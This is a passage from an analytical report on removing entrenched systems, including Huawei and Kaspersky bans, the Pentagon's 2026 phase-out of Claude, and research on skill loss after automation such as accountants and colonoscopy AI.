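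Such a plant can have a control system that is hard to replace and still have a reliable emergency stop. TSB was in nearly the opposite position after its cutover, because its telephone lines and branches depended on the same new platform as its website. Chemical engineers know from the start that a tank may overheat, so they have a strong reason to design a way to stop the process before production begins. Designers of banking systems have seldom faced a danger that forced them to do the same.

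The nationwide ground stop worked on a similar principle, but it relied on a procedure instead of a separate machine. The FAA kept new flights on the ground while controllers dealt with aircraft already in the air. This quickly reduced the workload on a failing network to what the remaining people and equipment, including some radio frequencies and radar feeds, could handle. Critical medical, police and military flights continued.

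Stopping safely is much easier than carrying on without the system. At Dallas, the FAA had another way to release flights from their gates, and people knew how to use it, but it couldn't handle the traffic. American Airlines' chief operating officer called it extremely slow, and the airline cancelled more than 530 flights that day. NIST's advice to design plants that can step down to manual operation has the same limit. A plant run by hand at a tenth of its normal output may protect its equipment and staff, but it will leave most of its customers without supplies.

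A safe stop also depends on the safety system staying independent, and some newer designs give up part of that independence by letting the safety system exchange information with the main controls. One supplier may provide both in a single device. This gives operators more information about the process, and the combined device must still meet the international standard for safety systems. But a plant that buys both from one supplier may no longer be able to replace its controls without also replacing the safety system.

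## Removals ordered by governments: Huawei, Kaspersky and Claude

The banks and San Francisco's transit agency chose when to start replacing their systems. In the three cases in this section, the US government ordered users to remove a system that worked, and many of them would have kept it. Rural American telephone companies had to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. Federal agencies had to remove antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and Pentagon staff had to stop using Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic.

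Government removal orders come close to an experiment in whether organisations can switch a system off, but governments also set the deadline, often after asking users how long they need. An operator may meet a seven-year deadline only because the deadline was generous, so the time and money a removal takes are better evidence of its difficulty than whether it was finished on time.

| Removal | Order | Deadline | Extensions | Cost | Exemptions | Outcome |
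|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE, US networks | Law of March 2020 | One year from an operator's first federal payment | Six months at a time | $4.98 billion approved | Operators outside the federal subsidy schemes | Unfinished in 2024, when about 40% of funded operators lacked the money to finish |
| Huawei, UK 5G networks | Announced July 2020, binding from October 2022 | Core by January 2023, all 5G equipment by end of 2027 | Core moved to December 2023 | Up to £2 billion (government estimate) | Full-fibre networks may keep up to 35% | BT slightly late on the core; 5G deadline still ahead |
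| Kaspersky, US civilian agencies | Directive of September 2017 | Start within 90 days; legal ban from October 2018 | None known | Unknown, probably small | At first, code inside other firms' products | Probably easy |
| Claude, Pentagon | 27 February 2026 | Six months | About a month in practice | Unknown | Critical missions with no alternative | Ended by 5 October 2026, according to the Pentagon |

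### Huawei in rural America

American officials feared that the Chinese state could use Huawei's equipment to spy on calls or disrupt networks. The largest American operators had bought very little of it, but many small rural operators had bought it because it was cheap. In 2020 Congress created a programme, known as "rip and replace", to pay smaller operators for removing equipment made by Huawei and by ZTE, another Chinese company.

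Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, approved costs of $4.98 billion. That left a shortfall of $3.08 billion, so the FCC could pay operators only about 40 cents for each dollar they needed.

A hypothetical operator with 100 masts and approved costs of $10 million would receive about $4 million, enough to replace 40 masts. It could replace only those and run two makers' equipment side by side, with two sets of spare parts and links between the two systems. Or it could order replacements for all 100 and hope that Congress pays the rest before the bills arrive. Either way, the first payment starts its one-year deadline. It can't simply switch off the other 60 masts, because in some valleys nobody else provides a signal for emergency calls.

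The FCC granted many extensions, and operators reported shortages of equipment and installation crews. In May 2024 the FCC's chair told Congress that about 40% of the funded operators could not finish without more money. Some were considering shutting down parts of their networks. In December 2024, four years after the first appropriation, Congress allowed the FCC to borrow the missing $3.08 billion.

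The order did get operators to start replacing equipment they would never otherwise have replaced. But Congress had legally required this of companies that couldn't afford it, and for four years it did not provide most of the money.

### Huawei in Britain

Britain's large operators used far more Huawei equipment. In January 2020 the government decided to limit Huawei's share of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks to 35%. In July, after American sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of chips, the government ordered operators to stop buying the company's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove all of it by the end of 2027.

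The day before the government announced that decision, BT's chief executive had said that removing Huawei from 5G would take at least five years and ideally seven. The government gave operators nearly seven and a half years. It estimated that its restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. BT put its own cost at about £500 million.

A long deadline makes removal cheaper because equipment wears out anyway. Suppose an operator has 7,000 masts and replaces the equipment on 1,000 of them each year. If it has seven years to remove one maker's products, it can buy from another maker whenever a replacement falls due. If it has two years, it must replace the equipment on 5,000 masts early, and find crews while every competitor is looking for them too.

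The government wanted Huawei removed sooner from the network core, the central computers that direct calls and data, where a fault or a spy could affect everyone. Operators originally had until January 2023, but the government extended the deadline to the end of that year because the pandemic and parts shortages had delayed the work. BT still missed the later deadline for a small part of its traffic. Operators have until the end of 2027 to finish the larger job of removing Huawei equipment from the masts.

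No operator in either country had to go without a mobile network, because Ericsson and Nokia made equivalent equipment. Even with these substitutes available, replacing the old equipment took years.

### Why Kaspersky was probably easy

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky's products on their computers, 60 days to plan the removal and 90 days to begin it. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a machine, and officials feared that the Russian government could exploit that. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy. Congress then banned federal use of its products from October 2018.

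US federal agencies had little Kaspersky software to remove. In November 2017 a Homeland Security official told Congress that about 15% of the agencies that had reported had found it. Kaspersky, which sued over the ban and lost, valued federal agencies' licences at less than $54,000. The main reasons for calling this an easy removal are those small numbers and the nature of the product.

Almost nothing depends on the output of antivirus software. An agency's payroll program doesn't take data from it, and clerks don't plan their work around it. A technician can remove it from 500 computers in an evening and install a rival product, and most people will notice only a different icon the next morning. A computer with no antivirus software for a day is at greater risk but still does its work, so even an emergency stop causes little disruption.

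The 2017 directive did not cover Kaspersky code that other companies had built into their own products, such as network equipment. The Daily Beast reported in May 2018 that agencies were struggling to remove this code. An agency may not know that a product contains it, and can't uninstall one component of a firewall that another company designed.

In 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling or updating its software in the United States. That September Kaspersky replaced its program on many customers' computers with a product called UltraAV, in some cases before the owners realised what was happening. Few core banking systems will ever be replaced this way.

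### The order against Claude

Claude is a large language model made by Anthropic, a program that follows written instructions to summarise documents, answer questions or write software. The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, began using it in 2024. In the second half of that year, Palantir, which builds data systems for armies and intelligence agencies, agreed to use Anthropic's tools in its Maven Smart System, according to *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products* by Judson, Wingrove and Eastland. By early 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

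Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed.

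On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would exclude the company as a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The Pentagon would have had little reason to threaten compulsion if it thought Claude was easy to replace.

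On 27 February, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies in a similar position six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and in the same announcement required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the military used Claude in the strikes.

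Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to stop using Claude. Lin notes that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another. The lawsuits that followed were about the wider penalties.

Reports date the supply-chain designation differently because it happened in stages. Hegseth announced it on 27 February, and the BBC dates it to that month. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The federal appeals court in Washington uses that date in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, dates the designation to 5 March, when the news became public.

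### One hundred and eighty days

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave the detailed instructions in a memo. Lin dates it to 5 March, but Reuters, CBS News and the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), date it to 6 March. Davies told military commanders to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Counting from 6 March, they had until 2 September, six days after the six-month deadline that Trump and Hegseth had announced.

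Davies wanted commanders to start with the most critical systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Commonwealth Bank and San Francisco's transit agency instead started where a failure would do little harm. Starting with the most critical systems makes sense if the danger lies in keeping the old product, but it gives engineers less chance to learn from mistakes on less important systems first.

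Davies could also grant exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" for critical national security work that had no viable alternative, according to Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026). The unit that applied had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. The requirement that there be no viable alternative comes close to the definition of entrenchment, since it describes a system that the Pentagon had the authority to remove but could not do without. The number of exemptions Davies granted would therefore measure entrenchment better than the completion date, but the Pentagon did not give that number when it later said that use had ended.

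Contractors had to certify by the same deadline that they no longer used Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected many requests for waivers. He told Reuters that a contractor may struggle to show that its software contains no open-source code from Anthropic. Agencies had the same trouble with Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

### What Maven used Claude for

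Analysts use Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, to find and sort satellite images, drone footage and other data. They fed some of that data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to the BBC. Officials also used Claude to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take people days. He was describing AI in general rather than Claude's share of the work, but his account gives an idea of how much an immediate stop might have disrupted military operations during a war.

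Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts (instructions to the model) and workflows (series of automated steps). Reuters reported in an article carried by Military Times that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as replace the model.

Changing the model may not be enough. Suppose one step in a workflow asks Claude to read 200 field reports and list every vehicle they mention, with its type, number and location. The next step puts each vehicle on a map. The replacement model reads the reports equally well but writes "about a dozen trucks" where Claude wrote "12", and the mapping step rejects the entry. An engineer can correct this in minutes once she knows about it. Testing hundreds of such steps to find which ones have changed takes much longer, especially where a wrong entry looks like a right one.

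In another respect the Pentagon was well placed to replace Claude. According to the evidence before Lin, once the Pentagon had installed a version of Claude, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what staff asked it. Pentagon officials at first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but later dropped that argument and said the danger was in future versions. The old model would therefore keep working while engineers installed its replacements. TSB, by contrast, lost its old platform almost as soon as it moved its customers.

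### Offices that stopped within hours

Trump's order also bound civilian agencies, and Lin describes how they responded. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude at once. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended all of Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems within a week, and leaders at Homeland Security told staff to block it with a firewall. Eight civilian agencies gave final orders to stop using Anthropic's products, most within hours.

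These agencies probably used Claude mainly as an assistant for employees to consult, with little other software depending on it. An employee who loses such an assistant can ask another model to draft a memo or write it herself. The Department of Health and Human Services was less sure how easily it could do without Claude. It announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it asked its staff to work out what depended on it and what could replace it.

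The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. Because this emergency stop had no fallback, the work stopped along with the tool.

The order bound the civilian agencies for only four weeks, because Lin suspended it on 26 March. Their experience shows that many offices could switch Claude off quickly, but not how they would have managed after six months without it.

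Private companies also moved fast. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported that, soon after the ban, an investor in defence start-ups said ten of his companies had backed away from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. An Anthropic partner that served the Food and Drug Administration switched to a rival model. However, trade associations told Lin of frozen partnerships and disrupted work at companies that had built Claude into what they sold to the government.

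### Staff who wanted to keep it

Many Pentagon users did not want to stop using Claude. A contractor told Reuters that technical staff had only recently persuaded military users to trust AI, and that they hated the order. The contractor thought Claude was the best model available and said that xAI's Grok often gave different answers to the same question. Developers would lose the *agents* (AI programs that carry out several steps on their own) they had built to search large amounts of data.

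Some staff deliberately delayed the move away from Claude and kept building workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the deadline. That expectation was reasonable at the time. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were very close to an agreement.

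Contractors faced a related choice between committing fully to another supplier and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. The second option keeps the old connections in place, so it means less work if the order is reversed and more if it isn't. People who doubt that an order will last have good reason to obey it slowly. Some of the Pentagon's delay may therefore reflect such doubts rather than technical difficulty.

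The military has to test and approve software before it can run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. If certifying replacements for every system that used Claude had taken 18 months from 6 March, the work would have finished in September 2027.

The Pentagon moved much faster than Saunders had described. In mid-March its chief AI officer said it would take over a month to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems. It may have saved time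 by approving several models at once and putting them into platforms that already had approval. Saunders was also describing how long a whole system could take, and a new model inside Maven may have needed less time.

### Ninety per cent

On 10 September, eight days after the 180-day deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A legal briefing, Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, gives 30 September as the Pentagon's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activity, so officials had apparently extended the original deadline by about a month.

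The 90% is hard to interpret because Michael did not explain what he was counting. If ten systems had used Claude and nine had moved, the tenth might still account for half the questions staff asked. People replacing a system also tend to leave the hardest part until last, but here the last tenth took only slightly longer than the average for the others. 10 September was 195 days after Trump's order, or about 22 days for each tenth of the work. The Pentagon said it was finished 25 days later.

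Accounts of Maven differ. Michael said that all the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources, including former defence officials and contractors, said that the Pentagon was still using Claude in the week before 5 October for analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Several described its use through Maven, but the BBC does not say when Maven switched. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former defence official, told the BBC that Claude's place in Maven would have made it difficult to remove quickly.

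Both accounts could be true if Palantir had changed Maven's main model months earlier while some units kept using Claude in their own workflows. But Michael had an interest in making the move look smooth, and some of the BBC's sources may have wanted it to look painful. I give more weight to the BBC's evidence that people were still using Claude somewhere in late September, since Michael had said a tenth of the work remained.

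They also disagree about the replacements. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He was defending his own decision, and the contractor who preferred Claude had spoken months earlier, when the rival models were older. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That difference is due at least as much to the Pentagon's general AI platform, where the official could not build agents, as to the choice of model.

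### The end of use, and the courts

On Monday 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC had asked about this after several people said staff were still using Claude widely. A spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement. The removal took seven months and a week from Trump's order, about five weeks longer than planned, and the BBC could not establish why it was late.

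Michael was more guarded on 20 November. Asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and also excluded supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses to allow, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That leaves room for other uses. In May he had described Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding security flaws in software, as a separate national security matter. According to press reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos in April. The Pentagon may have removed Claude from military operations and kept an Anthropic model for cyber defence.

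The courts did little to slow the removal. The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts heard the dispute. Lin's injunction in March suspended one designation along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, but it expressly allowed the Pentagon to move to other suppliers. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation.

Their final rulings also differed. On 27 August Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq explains that the law before Lin concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one before the appeals court covers "any person". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model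 and could in theory influence it through updates. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Quick for a swap, slow for a stop

Kahn reads the delay as a sign of how hard AI is to remove. She told the BBC that such systems "are not just plug and play" once an organisation has integrated them. The circumstances of the delay are good evidence for this. The Pentagon missed its deadline even though the President and the defence secretary had staked their authority on it, and some staff feared for their careers so much that they complied with an order they thought wasteful. During a war, the Pentagon was still relying on a supplier that it called a national security risk.

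But seven months is short compared with the other removals. Commonwealth Bank took about five years to replace its core, and Britain gave its operators more than seven years to remove Huawei from 5G. The Pentagon made its change in wartime, against the wishes of many users, and did not start on some of the most important systems until at least mid-April. By the definition used here, Claude was not entrenched there, because the department removed it and accepted the cost and risk. That cost may have been high, but the Pentagon has not shown what it spent on new software or how much work it lost. An organisation with a smaller budget might have decided to keep Claude.

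Claude was easier to replace than a bank's core system because the Pentagon had used it for only about two years and rival companies sold models that could do similar work. Claude also kept running until the replacements were ready, and it held no official ledger that engineers had to move without error. Removing Claude took longer than removing Kaspersky because analysts and other programs used its output.

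Trump ordered the government to stop using Claude immediately but, in the same announcement, gave the Pentagon six months. That allowance is stronger evidence of dependence than the five-week delay at the end. It shows that the Pentagon's leaders were unwilling to try stopping at once on the eve of a war, but it doesn't prove that they couldn't have. They might have accepted the disruption in an emergency, for example if they had discovered that Claude was giving commanders false targets.

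The removal also depended on the government's objection being to Anthropic and not to AI in general. The government conceded before Lin that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people can't readily inspect. If officials had found a dangerous flaw common to all such models, replacing Claude with ChatGPT or Grok would not have helped. They would have had to stop using AI for the work and give it back to people. The closest example was a few offices where, an official told Reuters, staff had gone back to searching large sets of data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

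## Studies of skill loss when automation is withdrawn

The Pentagon had used Claude for only about two years, so the staff who went back to searching data in Excel probably remembered how they had worked before. An organisation that automated a job twenty years ago can't count on its staff remembering. Even if its contract and machinery allow it to switch the software off in a minute, it may have nobody on staff who can do the work.

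Managers who count on a manual fallback to make an emergency stop affordable may discover this only after they have stopped the system.

Employees who once did the job by hand may forget how, but practice helps them. Those who joined after the software arrived may never have learned, so they have to start from the beginning. If the people who do know how leave, the organisation has to find a teacher before it can train anyone.

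Suppose a firm automates a job that takes 12 clerks to do by hand, and 20 of its clerks know how to do it. Two of the 20 leave each year, and their replacements learn only the software. After five years ten of the original clerks remain, so the firm can no longer do the job by hand, even though none of the ten has forgotten how.

### An accounting firm and its fixed assets

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studied an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Part of its business was keeping clients' records of fixed assets, which are things a company owns for years, such as buildings, machines and cars.

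The work is harder than it sounds because accounting and tax rules treat the same asset differently. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts spread the cost evenly over ten years, at €10,000 a year, but the tax rules let the client deduct a quarter of the remaining value each year. After two years the machine is worth €80,000 in the accounts and €56,250 for tax. An accountant has to record the difference of €23,750 and keep it up to date. If nobody does this for several years, across hundreds of assets, it becomes very hard to work out where the figures went wrong.

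In 2008 the firm bought software that did all this. Accountants typed in what an asset had cost and how to depreciate it, and the software calculated the figures and filled in the tax form. The firm withdrew it in 2015, after seven years. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on what is plainly the same firm, gives the period as over a decade.

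The researchers found the skill loss by accident. They went to the firm in November 2016 to ask about automation in general, and three experienced accountants said they were struggling to do fixed-asset work without the software. By September 2020 the researchers had held 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at the firm, two at the software's supplier and one at the national association of accounting firms.

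Only four of the 16 had experienced the skill loss themselves. Nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived or after it left, so the evidence is what they and their managers remembered. Their recollections agreed, and clients and the tax agency noticed the errors that followed. The study is therefore good evidence that the loss happened, but it can't show how large it was.

### What the accountants stopped paying attention to

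Rinta-Kahila and colleagues identify three kinds of attention that lapsed while the software was in use.

The accountants stopped following the steps of the work. They could press a key to see how the software had reached a figure, but they rarely did.

They also stopped keeping their knowledge up to date. One accountant told the researchers, "When the software 'understands' everything, you don't really need to know that much yourself." Tax law changed often, and the firm had made one employee, the "key user", responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the others. Another accountant recalled that she often didn't pay attention in the internal sessions, because the supplier would build any change in the law into the software anyway.

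Finally, the accountants stopped checking the software's reports before sending them to the tax agency, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the agency asked a question, one accountant copied the software's suggested answer into her reply.

None of this caused trouble at the time, because the software worked. The tax agency had fewer questions, and the accountants had more time for other clients. If the software had made a mistake every month, the accountants would have had to keep checking it and might have kept more of their skill. Even the explanations may have done harm, because it reassured the accountants to know they could look up an answer if they needed one.

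### Two loops

The researchers turned these observations into a model of feedback loops, like the one for technical debt described earlier. They started from a standard pattern called "shifting the burden", in which a quick remedy weakens the lasting one. For example, a tired person who drinks coffee instead of sleeping will want more coffee the next day.

The accountants could have found a lasting remedy for difficult work by becoming good at it, but that takes time and attention, and the software made the work easy immediately. Because nothing went wrong, they grew complacent, paid less attention and became less skilled. The work became harder for them to do unaided, which gave them more reason to rely on the software, but they would notice this only if they had to work without it.

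A second feedback loop involved the managers. The software saved time, which improved the firm's performance, so managers had no reason to worry about skills. They encouraged accountants to attend outside training but required only the key user to go, and they never tested what anyone knew. This made it easier for each accountant to stop paying attention.

The researchers fitted this model to the firm after the events, so the firm's history can't also be used to test it. Practising accountants who reviewed the model found that it applied to their own work, which makes it more plausible. The model doesn't specify how fast either loop runs, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell when during those seven years the skill was lost.

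### The feature nobody recognised

The firm's managers withdrew the software because they wanted a single accounting system for the whole company. They thought of this as a swap, but the new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets for that work.

The accountants asked for some of the old functions before the change but couldn't give a full list, because they didn't know everything the software did. One of them told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that the planners had mistaken the function that allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax records for a "luxury feature" and left it out.

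Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had been allocating the differences. According to the 2018 report, this had gone on for two years, though one accountant remembered noticing it after a year. A client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to call in consultants from the supplier whose product it had dropped, and they reconstructed the missing amounts in a spreadsheet. An accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

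The two reports together contain all three kinds of loss. One accountant had done the work by hand before 2008 and forgotten how. Another, according to the 2018 report, had never done it without the software. The key user, whom the firm had relied on to keep the knowledge, had opposed the change and left soon after the decision, taking much of the remaining knowledge with them.

The head of the unit could still do the work herself and was surprised that her staff couldn't. When she asked one of them where some numbers in a tax report came from, the employee said the software's report. She and the other managers refused to automate the task again straight away because they believed accountants ought to have this skill.

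### Two years to relearn

The accountants relearned the work partly by studying how the old software had done it. They could still open past clients' records in it, and they extracted spreadsheets to work out how it had calculated each figure. They also read its manual and the tax law, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote instructions for next time. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent staff on courses at the Chamber of Commerce, this time making attendance compulsory.

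Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that the accountants' skills were clearly improving by the middle of 2017, about two years after the withdrawal, but did not establish that those skills had fully recovered. One accountant, who had mostly done ordinary bookkeeping, now spent most of her time on fixed assets. The firm later automated some of the repetitive steps again, while trying to make sure that whole teams understood the work.

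The firm had several advantages that another organisation might lack. The old software still opened, its supplier was still in business and willing to help, and the rules were public. Above all, the firm could correct a wrong tax report months later. Two years of relearning is tolerable for that kind of task, but not in an emergency, when people have to do the work properly on the first day.

### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

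Medical researchers have measured how doctors perform without AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs now analyse the video and mark anything suspicious on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

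*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were 31% lower after its introduction (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

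For every 100 patients examined without AI, the doctors found adenomas in about six fewer than before. If AI caused the fall, that is a serious loss of skill for doctors who had performed thousands of these examinations.

But the researchers used existing records and did not assign doctors to AI at random, so other changes at the same time could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, and busier doctors may have missed more. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

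Detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher, which surprised the researchers. Chance could explain some of that pattern, because a centre that scores unusually well in one period has often been lucky and tends to score closer to average in the next, with or without AI.

### Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone

A Norwegian trial produced a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori helped to run both this trial and the Polish study, so the differing results did not come from opposing groups of researchers.

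The Norwegian researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to identify the growth.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

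An odds ratio of 1 means no change, so neither group had clearly lost or gained skill. Six of the 13 doctors did worse after the AI than before it, five did better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

Most of the apparent rise in the inexperienced doctors' rate, from 31.9% to 36.3%, comes from a change in who did the examinations. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, while doctors who had found more polyps from the start did far more examinations. The odds ratio, which adjusts for this, is close to 1. The inexperienced doctors' patients were also older in the last phase, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors find more polyps in older patients and in those without the disease, so the change in patients could have hidden a small loss of skill.

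The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish decline. The two results are therefore less contradictory than they seem from their headlines.

The Polish and Norwegian results might differ for two reasons. First, the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they had never come to depend on its markings, losing it would have affected them little. Second, the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping, and a doctor might lose that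 habit quite quickly.

If that is right, the first days after a sudden stop would be the most dangerous, and the Norwegian trial could easily have missed a brief drop in performance. Suppose a doctor's detection rate falls by 6 points for the first 20 examinations without AI and then recovers. Averaged over 100 examinations, the fall is only 1.2 points. Neither study measured how quickly performance recovered.

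Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after they began using it, and the best doctors kept improving. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice, which could have concealed some loss of skill.

### Learners who had help

While experienced doctors can lose a skill, beginners who always have help may never learn it. Several researchers have tested this in experiments that assigned AI help at random, which avoids the main weakness of the Polish study.

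Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam where no AI was allowed. Pupils with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

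In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete a task with a software library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but the programmers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning.

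Not every experiment finds harm. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool did better on a writing test without AI the next day than those who had practised without the tool. The tool had shown them good examples that they could apply to their own letters. A programmer who pastes in working code without reading it has much less to learn from.

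These experiments measure whether people learn a skill, so they can't show whether an expert would lose one. They are also short. A programmer who learned little about a library in one session could probably learn it properly in another, but no experiment has lasted long enough to test what a programmer could do alone after five years of having an assistant write all her code.

### Is "AI lock-in" already under way?

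In their 2026 position paper *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, Kim, Lee and colleagues define AI lock-in as a process in which people rely on AI so heavily that they lose skills and become less able to function independently, which leaves them vulnerable if the AI becomes unavailable or compromised. They argue that this has begun for individuals, societies and countries, and that a service failure or a geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. They want people to act before the dependence becomes irreversible.

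Their term covers more than vendor lock-in, because someone who can switch freely between AI suppliers may still have forgotten how to work without AI. But it is narrower than entrenchment, which can also happen to an organisation whose staff remember how to do the work by hand but are too few to do it.

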